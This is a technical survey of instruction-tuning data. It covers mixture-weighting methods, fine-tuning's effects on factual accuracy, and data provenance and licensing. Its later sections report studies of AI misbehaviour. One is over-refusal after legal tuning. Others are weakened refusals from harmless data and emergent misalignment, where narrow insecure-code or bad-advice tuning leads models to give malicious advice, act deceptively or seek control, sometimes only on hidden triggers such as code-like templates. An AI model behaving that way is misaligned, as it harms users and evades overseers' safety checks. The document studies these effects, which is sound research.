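The original proportions $p_s^{(0)}$ keep a small source from dominating the mixture after a few high rewards, and $\beta$ determines how strongly rewards affect the proportions. The last term guarantees each of the $K$ sources a minimum share, so the program can detect whether a rarely sampled source becomes useful later.

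These are average scores on ten tests:

| Method | Tülu 2 data, 1B model | Tülu 2 data, 8B model | Tülu 3 data, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 24.84 | 46.68 | 28.67 |
| Proportional sampling | 26.67 | 50.00 | 31.42 |
| Best earlier method that adapts during training | 26.99 | 50.99 | 31.68 |
| DynamixSFT | 27.70 | 52.57 | 33.07 |

Equal shares probably did badly because the sources differ so much in size. The Tülu 2 collection has about 320,000 examples from 16 datasets, so equal shares would repeat each of LIMA's roughly 1,000 examples about 20 times per epoch.

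Some of the 2.57-point gain over proportional sampling on the larger model may come from other differences in training. All ten scores behind the 50.00 match those that Lambert and colleagues published for their Tülu 2 model, which suggests that Shin and colleagues reused them. The 1.58-point lead over the best earlier adaptive method is a fairer comparison, as are the gains of 1.0 and 1.7 points on the smaller model.

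It's also odd that the reward works as well as it does, because it measures how quickly the model gets better at predicting a batch it has just trained on. A source full of near-identical answers could score well even if the model learned nothing useful from it.

*TANDEM* (2026) describes a method that uses held-out examples instead. The program makes two copies of a model and trains both for a few steps, one on the training data and the other on the training data plus held-out examples from the same sources. It then compares their losses on each source's training data:

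$$p_s \leftarrow \Pi\left(p_s - \eta\,\left[L_s(\theta_{\text{extra}}) - L_s(\theta_{\text{train}})\right]\right)$$

If the extra examples lowered the loss on a source, the bracket is negative and the source gets more weight. The factor $\eta$ sets the size of the change, and $\Pi$ adjusts the results so that they are not negative and sum to one. The two copies start each comparison with the same parameters, so differences between them do not build up from one comparison to the next. Unlike DynamixSFT, TANDEM finds the proportions before the final training run and keeps them fixed during it.

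On 99 academic tasks in six categories, a model with 500 million parameters averaged 83.3 with TANDEM and 82.5 with equal weights, over three runs. The paper has a good explanation for the small gain. Suppose the goal is to minimise total loss on new examples, with each source counting equally. If the model never overfits, its loss is the same on new examples as on training examples, so training with equal weights already minimises that total. Other weights can help only if the model does better on examples it has seen than on new ones, which happens when training repeats a small source too often.

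The paper's pretraining results fit this account. With plenty of data, TANDEM barely lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25.74 to 25.43. When the model had to reuse the smaller sources, perplexity fell from 31.53 to 28.07. However, the argument applies only when the goal is to predict the sources themselves. If the goal is to do well on a coding benchmark, it gives no reason to prefer equal weights.

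Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, uses a simpler signal, the loss on each source during an ordinary tuning run. The method fits a curve to each source,

$$L_s(D) = a_s D^{-\alpha_s} + b_s$$

where $D$ is the number of training steps. Sources get more weight if their loss falls slowly (a small $\alpha_s$), levels off at a high value $b_s$, or is still well above that value. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, this meant 25% more data on using tools, 15% more software engineering and 8% less chat. Scores rose by 3.8 points on a coding test, 3.6 on tool use, 2.0 on general knowledge and 1.8 on competition mathematics.

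The fitted curves are hardly convincing. For four of the five sources with published fits, $a_s$ is below $10^{-10}$, so the curve is practically flat and $\alpha_s$ has no real meaning. The new mixture was compared only with Zhang's own manual mixture, and a planned second stage to account for interactions between sources has not been run. The scores may have improved simply because the new mixture had more data on tools and software, a change someone could have tried by hand.

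### Estimating the gain from a small change

Instead of comparing whole mixtures, a program can ask what would happen to the score if one source had slightly more weight. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, calculate this directly. They draw equally from all sources and multiply each source's loss by $p_s$, which has the same average effect as drawing the source more or less often. The proportions then appear in the training formula as ordinary numbers. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

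$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_s p_s \nabla L_s(\theta)$$

so a small increase in $p_s$ shifts the new weights by $-\eta \nabla L_s(\theta)$. By the chain rule, the effect on the loss on a validation set, a set of examples that represents the goal, is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{\partial p_s} = -\eta\; \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta') \cdot \nabla L_s(\theta)$$

One method uses a program that alternates between training a proxy model and updating $p_s$, the proportion of each source $s$, so it needs only one proxy in total. To update $p_s$, the program compares the gradient of the loss on source $s$ with the gradient of the validation loss. A gradient, $\nabla L$, is the direction in weight space in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the opposite way. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on $s$ also lowers the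 validation loss, so the program raises $p_s$. If they point in opposite directions, it lowers $p_s$.

Tan and colleagues used FastMix to search for a mixture of eight kinds of tuning data with a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy model, then used that mixture to tune a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 115.9 for RegMix and 117.4 for CLIMB, which narrows its search over several rounds of proxy models. The model tuned on the FastMix mixture scored highest on all four tests, with an average of 65.4, compared with 59.9 for CLIMB, the second-best method.

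RegMix and CLIMB each trained 64 proxies in this comparison, at about 1.8 GPU-hours per proxy, because the researchers lacked the compute for more. The compute saving therefore comes almost entirely from training one proxy instead of 64. RegMix normally uses hundreds of proxies, so the comparison understates its usual compute. It also puts RegMix's scores at a disadvantage, since the method's predictions improve with more proxies.

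FastMix accounts for only the next training step, so it can undervalue a source that helps later. Tan and colleagues saw this problem in their own searches, where some sources mattered most at the start and others only after long training. They also warn that a program choosing the proportions can put nearly all the weight on one or two sources. A penalty for uneven weights prevented this on clean academic data but often failed on industrial data. They found that a hard limit, such as never repeating a source more than three times, was more reliable.

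Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalMix*, estimate the effect of small changes from finished runs. They tuned 512 models of half a billion parameters on random mixtures of five kinds of Tülu 3 data. For each run, they also recorded three properties $x$ of the pool from which they drew the examples, which roughly measure its difficulty, complexity and writing quality. They then assumed that

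$$\text{score} \approx g(x) + \sum_s r_s(x) \log p_s$$

The term $g(x)$ is the score expected from the pool regardless of the mixture, and $r_s(x)$ is the return on source $s$. The logarithm makes returns diminish, since raising a source's share from 5% to 10% helps as much as raising it from 20% to 40%. To estimate the returns, a program first predicts the scores and log-proportions from $x$ alone. It then subtracts these predictions from the actual values and measures how the remaining differences in log-proportions relate to those in score.

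The best mixture then follows from a short calculation. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one source to another must change nothing, so $r_s/p_s$ must be the same for all sources with a positive return. The proportions are therefore

$$p_s = \frac{\max(r_s, 0)}{\sum_u \max(r_u, 0)}$$

If three sources had returns of 3, 1 and −0.5, for example, they would make up 75%, 25% and 0% of the mixture. Tang and colleagues also tested a search version, which predicts the scores of 100,000 random mixtures and averages the 100 mixtures with the highest predicted scores, as RegMix does.

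### What the methods optimise

These methods optimise different objectives. RegMix minimised the loss on one collection of web text, TANDEM minimised the loss on held-out examples from the sources, and ADMIRE-BayesOpt and CausalMix sought to maximise the average score on a set of benchmarks. FastMix requires a differentiable objective, so it uses the loss on sample answers instead of accuracy. Tan and colleagues tried to estimate gradients for accuracy itself, but their search rarely converged.

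A benchmark average is closer to what developers want, but it can hide losses. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models that Tang and colleagues tuned on 800,000 examples:

| Skill | Equal weights | CausalMix, formula | CausalMix, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 60.85 | 57.14 | 59.35 |
| Reasoning | 64.55 | 64.03 | 62.88 |
| Mathematics | 59.03 | 58.51 | 58.63 |
| Coding | 53.61 | 65.52 | 64.43 |
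| Following instructions | 68.58 | 68.21 | 67.47 |
| Safety | 53.49 | 57.65 | 60.95 |
| Average | 60.02 | 61.84 | 62.28 |
| Average on tests not used in the search | 49.55 | 49.09 | 47.98 |

Both versions raised the average by improving coding and safety, while the other four skills got slightly worse. On tests the search did not use, equal weights beat both versions and every other mixture compared. Of the two versions, the one with the higher average on the search tests scored lower on these unused tests.

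Chen and colleagues found much the same in their 460 runs. The mixture with the best average on the 12 development tests was no longer a good choice once they added five unseen tests. Even the mixture with the best average across all 17 tests ranked near the bottom on HumanEval's coding problems. Choosing mixtures by the unseen tests alone also worked badly, so they recommend judging a mixture on as wide a range of tests as possible.

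FastMix optimized its mixture only for two sets of school-level mathematics problems, yet the result also beat other methods' mixtures on coding and graduate-level science. Perhaps long, careful reasoning helps with all three subjects, so optimizing for one could improve the others. The same search might not find a good mixture for casual conversation or safety, which these tests did not cover.

### Using a mixture with another model or dataset

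Any method that searches with a small proxy model assumes that the best mixture for the proxy is also good for the large model. RegMix's rank correlation of 0.97 across a thousandfold difference in model size strongly supports this assumption in pretraining. In instruction tuning, Chen and colleagues' search reached 59.19 on the 7-billion-parameter model when it used results from the smallest proxies, and 59.35 when it used results from full-size models. The loss of 0.16 points is small, but the total range was about three points.

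However, the sources that mattered varied with model size. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each dataset influenced each test score and found similar patterns at 3 and 7 billion parameters, but many more influential datasets at half a billion. In the TANDEM experiments, larger models needed less weight on small sources, probably because they memorise repeated examples more easily. Tan and colleagues advise caution with any proxy model below half a billion parameters. In their industrial work, such models gave very noisy proportions, even when the researchers used RegMix for the search.

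Changing the data may be a bigger problem than changing the model. Siboni and Rostami's estimates of how sources affect one another carried over well between models but poorly between two sets of scientific papers. CausalMix addresses this by taking the properties of the data pool into account. Tang and colleagues used returns estimated from Tülu 3 data to calculate a mixture for a new set of long worked solutions, then tuned a different model, Qwen3-4B, on that mixture. The model averaged 66.66 on mathematics and code, compared with 63.80 with equal weights and 61.40 with RegMix's mixture.

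This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because a single proportion defines a mixture of only mathematics and code. Knowing the pool's properties also helped only modestly on the original data. A simpler regression that did not use them scored 61.30 on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 61.84 and 62.28 for the two versions of CausalMix.

Published rankings of the methods also vary between experiments. DoReMi, an older method that favours sources on which a small model lags behind a reference model, did worse than equal weights in TANDEM's tuning experiment and worse than the original Tülu 3 mixture in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it beat equal weights by 2.7 points in the smallest of Tang and colleagues' experiments. RegMix beat the original Tülu 3 mixture in Chen and colleagues' tests but did worse than equal weights on Qwen3-4B. A developer who tries one of these methods should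 therefore also train on equal and proportional mixtures, which need no search, and repeat each run with several seeds.

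## Effects on factual accuracy, refusals and wider conduct

The tests developers use to choose a mixture mostly measure skills such as mathematics and coding. A model can do well on all of them and still state more falsehoods, agree to dangerous requests more often, or give malicious advice on subjects its tuning data did not cover.

### Facts the base model lacks

A medical forum answer might give the correct half-life of an obscure drug. If the base model already has that number stored, training on the answer teaches it to give the number when asked. If not, training still makes that number more probable, but the model may also learn more generally to answer questions about drugs with a precise figure, even when it has none stored. Checking the corpus for errors would not catch this problem, because the forum answer is true.

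Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short factual questions like "Where is Paris located?" They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of these 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

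The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and accuracy had fallen furthest where the share of unknown facts was highest. A linear formula fitted the results well:

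$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts include only examples the model has learned to answer correctly. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end. It fell less steeply on kinds of question absent from training.

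Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this decline. The model correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted, both early and late in training. But at the earlier point it attempted only 58.7% of all questions, so it answered about 36% of the full set correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers.

This experiment tested one model on answers of a few words, with no other tasks in the mixture. Most corpora also get far fewer than fifty passes, so the results at the peak are more relevant to ordinary tuning. However, Gekhman and colleagues point out that stopping early is harder with many tasks that peak at different times. A small source that a developer repeats ten times could be well past its peak when the rest of the corpus is not.

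In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) came closer to ordinary practice by tuning Llama 2 models on the Tülu 2 mixture and on MedInstruct, a set of 52,000 synthetic medical examples. Even on medical questions, GPT-4 rated these models' answers as less factual than those of a model tuned on only 1,000 general examples with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. When a fully tuned model made an error, the wrong words often came from training examples on similar subjects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of the answer also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

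### Learned guessing or interference

These errors have two main explanations. The model may learn to answer without knowing, or new facts may overwrite similar old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue mostly for the second. They first reproduced the earlier result on newer models. Accuracy on facts the model knew before tuning reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set had only known facts.

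They then taught a model the locations of invented places. Some had names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After training on a million of these facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names and by no more than 4 points when they had codes. This suggests that the loss did not come from a general habit of guessing, which should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

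Their explanation treats the model's memory as a table of associations. Learning that a new place is in country $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $k$ is the model's internal representation of a place, $u$ is the direction that favours a given answer, $\bar u$ is the average of those directions under the model's current prediction, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the model. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece.

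This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't quite rule out learned guessing. A model might learn to guess only about places whose names are odd codes, and questions about real cities would not reveal that.

A second study, *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), suggests that guessing matters as well. It used 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a set of human-written conversations. GPT-5-mini split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual one. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed, so the model could not reliably recall roughly a fifth of the facts in this ordinary dataset.

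The researchers then varied the share of known claims in the responses while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. They tested each tuned model on 500 varied subjects, such as companies and places, and on biographies of 500 people:

| Known share of factual claims | Varied subjects: claims supported by evidence | Varied subjects: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
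|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

All three training sets had the same 302 refusals, yet the model trained only on known claims declined to write far more of the biographies. It seems to have learned to answer only when it has relevant knowledge, which interference between similar facts doesn't obviously explain. The percentages cover only the answers that a model gave, so part of the improvement comes from skipping obscure people. Oddly, 50% and 0% gave nearly the same results, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' formula would predict a steady decline. The number of claims per response also varied, which may have made the comparison less clear.

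The two explanations are compatible because the studies measured different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted facts that a model had learned and then lost. The biography test probably included many people the model had never learned about.

To limit interference, Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its predictions moved away from those of a copy saved after the first pass. The model learned the new facts almost as well, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. Training just the attention modules also protected old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a real instruction set, standard tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, a much smaller drop than in the controlled experiment, while each remedy raised it to about 85%.

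To limit guessing, Becker and colleagues removed unknown claims from the training responses. The share of claims in biographies that were supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, most of them requests for creative writing. When the same base model was tuned on Tülu 3, a larger mixture, only 34.4% of its claims in biographies were supported. Later stages of training may help more, since the figure for the published versions of Olmo 3 was 30.7% after instruction tuning and 51.8% after reinforcement learning.

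### Learning new facts and losing other habits

Tuning on facts can also change how a model responds to other prompts. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tuned each of three finished assistants with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and short answers. One set came from energy and engineering documents, the other from biomedical articles published after the models' release. After the biomedical tuning, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 71% to 9%.

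Most of this seems to be a change in style. The typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in all lowercase urging a friend to vote, the tuned model wrote a single sentence that included a capital letter. The researchers scored MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The model didn't have to write anything, so its scores barely changed, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem.

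Their remedy is to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training begins, and then to keep the tuned model close to those answers. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + 0.25\;\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]$$

where $h$ is a general instruction with the beginning of the original model's answer, $p_0$ is the original model's prediction of the next token and $p_\theta$ is the tuned model's. The second term is zero when the two agree. The researchers also tried keeping the model close to other kinds of text. These are averages over the three models and two subjects, in percentage points:

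| Text used to hold the model in place | Gain on new facts | Change on IFEval | Average loss on five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | 14.0 | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | 15.7 | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| The original model's answers, as plain text | 15.0 | −4.0 | 3.1 |
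| The original model's answers, with its full predictions | 15.5 | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The fourth row is closest to an ordinary mixture, in which a developer adds general examples with someone else's answers. These examples prevented most of the loss, but examples with the model's own answers worked better. The difference was largest for SmolLM3, whose MMLU score fell by 12 to 18 points with the dataset's answers. Shi and colleagues measured whether the models learned new facts and kept old skills, so their results don't show whether replay also reduces false statements.

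Another remedy changes the weight of individual tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the damage to tokens where the model is confident of one word and the training response has another. For example, if a model is confident that a picture caption should say "ball", it has to change a lot to produce "truncated icosahedron". The method multiplies each token's loss by the model's uncertainty at that point, on a scale from 0 to 1. In tests with Qwen3-4B tuned on mathematics, this reduced the average drop on three general tests from 4.6 points to 1.0, with almost the same gain in mathematics. But it also weakens corrections where the model is confidently wrong, and in a medical corpus those may be the most important examples.

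In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects more broadly. They tuned seven finished models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical mixtures of 60,000 examples, half of them general, and ran tests drawn from 28 benchmarks. In both fields, the largest changes were in robustness, such as performance in other languages, and in default behaviour, such as how much a model writes and when it refuses. After legal tuning, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on academic knowledge and IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. The effects also varied greatly between models tuned on the same data. Legal tuning shortened answers by more than a third in the Llama and Gemma models but by only 3.4% in the Qwen models.

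When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with an equally large sample of general data from Tülu 3, some abilities held up better and others worse.

### Refusals

Training on the Tülu 3 sample made the models worse in some respects, including at refusing unsafe requests. This general mixture weakened refusals more than the legal one did, though neither was meant to make the models more compliant.

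*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, summarises two earlier findings on this risk. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that tuning on harmless instruction datasets alone could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. A 2024 study by He and colleagues found that a small number of examples could have this effect if they were chosen for that purpose from a much larger harmless set. Harmless examples must therefore differ a lot in how much they weaken refusals, and a filter that looks for dangerous content would pass all of them.

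Part of the reason may be that nearly every response in such a corpus does what the user asked, so the model sees few examples of declining. That can't be the whole explanation, because tuning can also make models refuse too much. In the CapTrack tests, some requests lacked the information needed to answer them. After legal instruction tuning, the Llama models complied with 17.5% fewer of these requests and the Gemma models with 54.9% fewer, mostly because they refused outright.

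The best evidence that safety examples can teach refusals without much harming other skills comes from the Tülu 3 experiments described earlier, in which removing the safety data sharply lowered the model's safety score but hardly changed its scores in mathematics and chat. But that model started as a base model, so the comparison doesn't show how many examples would restore refusals in a finished assistant that had lost them. Replay might help, since the replayed answers could include the original model's own refusals, but Shi and colleagues did not test safety behaviour.

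### Broad misconduct from narrow data

A model that refuses less produces harmful output only when a user asks for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes reduced refusal from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, often in response to innocent questions.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and gave no warning of them. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

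Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to catch.

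To find out why, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after tuning. One pattern that grew stronger was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this pattern to the original model made it misbehave, and suppressing it in the tuned models made them behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Bad medical advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than a careful one, so training on it makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious character on other questions too.

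*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause of this misconduct as contested, because each explanation rests on different models and data. But the type of training data does affect the kind of misconduct. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

### Diluting bad data with good

Bad examples would normally be a small minority of a mixed corpus. Wang and colleagues varied their share in a set of 6,000 examples. Misconduct appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The model's internal pattern linked to characters who behave badly was already stronger at 5%, before the test questions revealed any misconduct. The misconduct seemed easy to reverse, since training on about 120 examples of secure code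 reduced its rate to 0.1% in a model previously trained on insecure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) makes these results look less reassuring. The study tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Both models seemed fine on the usual questions, and GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to answer in a template that looked like code, GPT-4o's rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%, and GPT-4.1 reached 31.2%. Some harmful answers appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

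Another test tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The tuned model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful. Dilution had tied the harmful behaviour to fish-related prompts. Training on good examples afterwards had a similar weakness, since models could still misbehave in code-like contexts after 10,000 helpful conversations. One of the original controls had the same problem. GPT-4.1 tuned on insecure code for teaching gave harmful answers when the new prompt also mentioned education.

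A source of bad medical advice in a corpus might leave a model's general conduct intact and mainly affect its answers to medical questions, or to prompts written in that source's style. A general safety test could easily miss this. Changing the training method doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites an experiment in which no method kept the narrow bad behaviour while completely preventing the broad kind. Corpus builders don't want even the narrow behaviour, so they may find it more useful to identify the examples responsible. The paper takes that approach and finds that some bad examples contribute more than others.

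### Ordinary mistakes in forum and medical data

All these experiments used deliberately bad data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that tuning on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. A forum answer with the wrong dose is also different from 6,000 answers that a model was told to get wrong. If the explanation about characters is right, scattered mistakes should do less harm, though this is only a prediction. Such mistakes are more likely to come from a well-meaning person who sometimes gets things wrong than from a malicious one.

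Wang and colleagues partly tested whether real human errors in training data lead models to give harmful answers, as deliberately bad data does. They tuned GPT-4o on human-written data with natural faults, including 6,000 functions with security flaws from public software and 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and compared the results with those from good data of the same kinds. Some of the tuned models did give harmful answers, but they had also started to write incoherently, and models trained on good data behaved almost as badly. Models that stayed coherent gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time, whichever dataset they were trained on, so the human errors didn't reproduce the effect of deliberately bad data.

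The one exception was a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which already gave dangerous replies to some questions, including unprompted suggestions of suicide to people who described a problem in their lives. Tuning it on harmless human data as much as tripled its rate of harmful answers, though only in areas where it already had problems. A developer who tunes someone else's model could therefore make an existing fault worse without adding any bad data.

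The human datasets did not include medical advice. They included general questions and answers from the public, but the researchers had picked the "bad" ones for faults such as a missing graph or a breach of content rules, so that set provides little evidence about the effects of wrong answers. The likely effects of a corpus like MeditronFO's, in which model judges flagged around a tenth of the answers, are therefore unclear. That share is below the 25% at which subtly wrong health advice caused visible misconduct, but above the 5% at which Wang and colleagues saw internal changes and Dubiński and colleagues saw harmful answers to code-like prompts. Both thresholds come from deliberately bad data, whereas many of the flagged answers may have only minor faults. A direct test would tune a base model on a realistic mixture twice, once with the natural errors and once with corrected answers,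 and then ask both models questions in the style of each source.

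## Tracing where the data came from and under what licence

Testing a model in the style of each of its sources requires knowing what those sources were. Provenance is the record of where an example came from, who or what wrote it, how people altered it and what licence it has. Most public mixtures have large gaps in this record, and legal conditions tend to get lost along with the history.

### From a forum post to a collection of collections

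All public posts on Stack Exchange have a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA), according to the site's *What is the license for the content I post?*. The licence lets anyone reuse a text if they credit its author and publish any adaptation under the same terms. Its version depends on the post's date, which the page shows along with the author's username. Posts from before 8 April 2011 have version 2.5, posts from then until 1 May 2018 have version 3.0, and newer ones have version 4.0.

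A researcher then downloads the community's data dump, a file of all its posts. Each post still has an ID, a date, a score, its author's user number and its licence version, but most of this is lost when the researcher reduces the thread to an instruction and a response. A participant in *Fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, a 2025 discussion on the network's forum, quotes the licence file that comes with the dump. Under its terms, anyone who republishes a post should name the site, link to the original question, and name each author with a link to their profile. A record with only an instruction and a response has no field for these details.

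Next, a teacher model writes a new answer. The record no longer includes the people who answered the student, and other facts become relevant, such as which model wrote the replacement, with what prompt and under what terms. The model's name can be vague. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found that the most common generator of synthetic text datasets was listed as "ChatGPT", with no version given.

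Finally, one team merges the new dataset into a collection, and another team merges that collection with others. Real datasets have followed this path. OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues' corpus, includes questions from Stack Exchange's physics community with answers by QwQ-32B. The Logics-STEM collection draws on OpenThoughts3 and three other sets, and is itself one of the 17 datasets in Rufus-Air. If the coin question survived every team's filters, Rufus-Air's list would credit it to Logics-STEM, whose page gives the licence as CC BY 4.0. That licence requires credit but not share-alike, so the share-alike condition on the student's own words would have been lost at some step.

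Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used AI agents to trace which datasets were built from which others. Starting from 83 popular tuning datasets, the agents read project pages, papers and blog posts, and followed each source back to its own sources. They found 430 datasets joined by 971 links. The chains were longest in mathematics, with an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose data. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the examples were redundant because Self-Instruct's data had entered the collection by more than one route.

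That count covers only examples whose instruction, input and response all match exactly. If two teams used different teacher models to answer the coin question, the method would treat the results as unrelated examples. The agents also depend on what dataset creators wrote down, so they miss any source that nobody mentioned.

### Checking licences by hand

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers, carried out the first large audit of tuning data. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 44 collections, including Flan, Alpaca, LIMA and Open Assistant, which together contain 1,858 datasets.

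For each dataset, annotators first gathered every licence reported by the collection itself and by GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data, not just to the accompanying code. A label on Hugging Face counted only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it. The annotators recorded whether the licence allowed commercial use, whether it required attribution and whether it had a share-alike condition. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

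The three sites listed no licence for between 69% and 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced this to 31% by checking the creators' own pages and papers.

The audit also reports that more than half of the licences on these sites were wrong, but the share of Hugging Face labels that were definitely wrong is closer to a quarter. Hugging Face had a licence label for 569 of the datasets. The annotators put 260 of these in the same category of permitted use and 134 in a different one. For the other 175, they found no licence from the creators. Those labels may be guesses, or the uploaders may have known something that the annotators couldn't trace.

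The mistakes that matter most to a developer concern the 432 datasets that the annotators classed as non-commercial or academic-only. These counts follow from the audit's detailed results:

| Site | Labelled as allowing commercial use | No licence given | Labelled as restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

Labels on Hugging Face listed 122 datasets as available for commercial use, against their creators' terms. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often wrongly assumed that the code licence in a GitHub repository covered the data.

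The restricted group includes datasets generated by OpenAI's models, because the audit treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. But those terms are a contract with the person who used the model to generate the text, and they may not bind someone who downloads it later. The number of restricted datasets therefore depends partly on a disputed point of law.

Following the licences would also have changed what a model learned. Responses in restricted datasets were on average at least six times as long as those in commercially usable ones, and the restricted datasets included more creative writing, brainstorming and explanation. A cautious company in 2023 would have been left with a lot of classification, translation and short answers.

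### From dataset licences to source terms

Longpre and colleagues extended the audit to 108 text collections with about 3,700 datasets, and checked each dataset's own licence and the terms of the websites and models used to create it. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, and these held 21% of the tokens. But 99.8% of the tokens had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of their sources, often because OpenAI's models had written some of the text.

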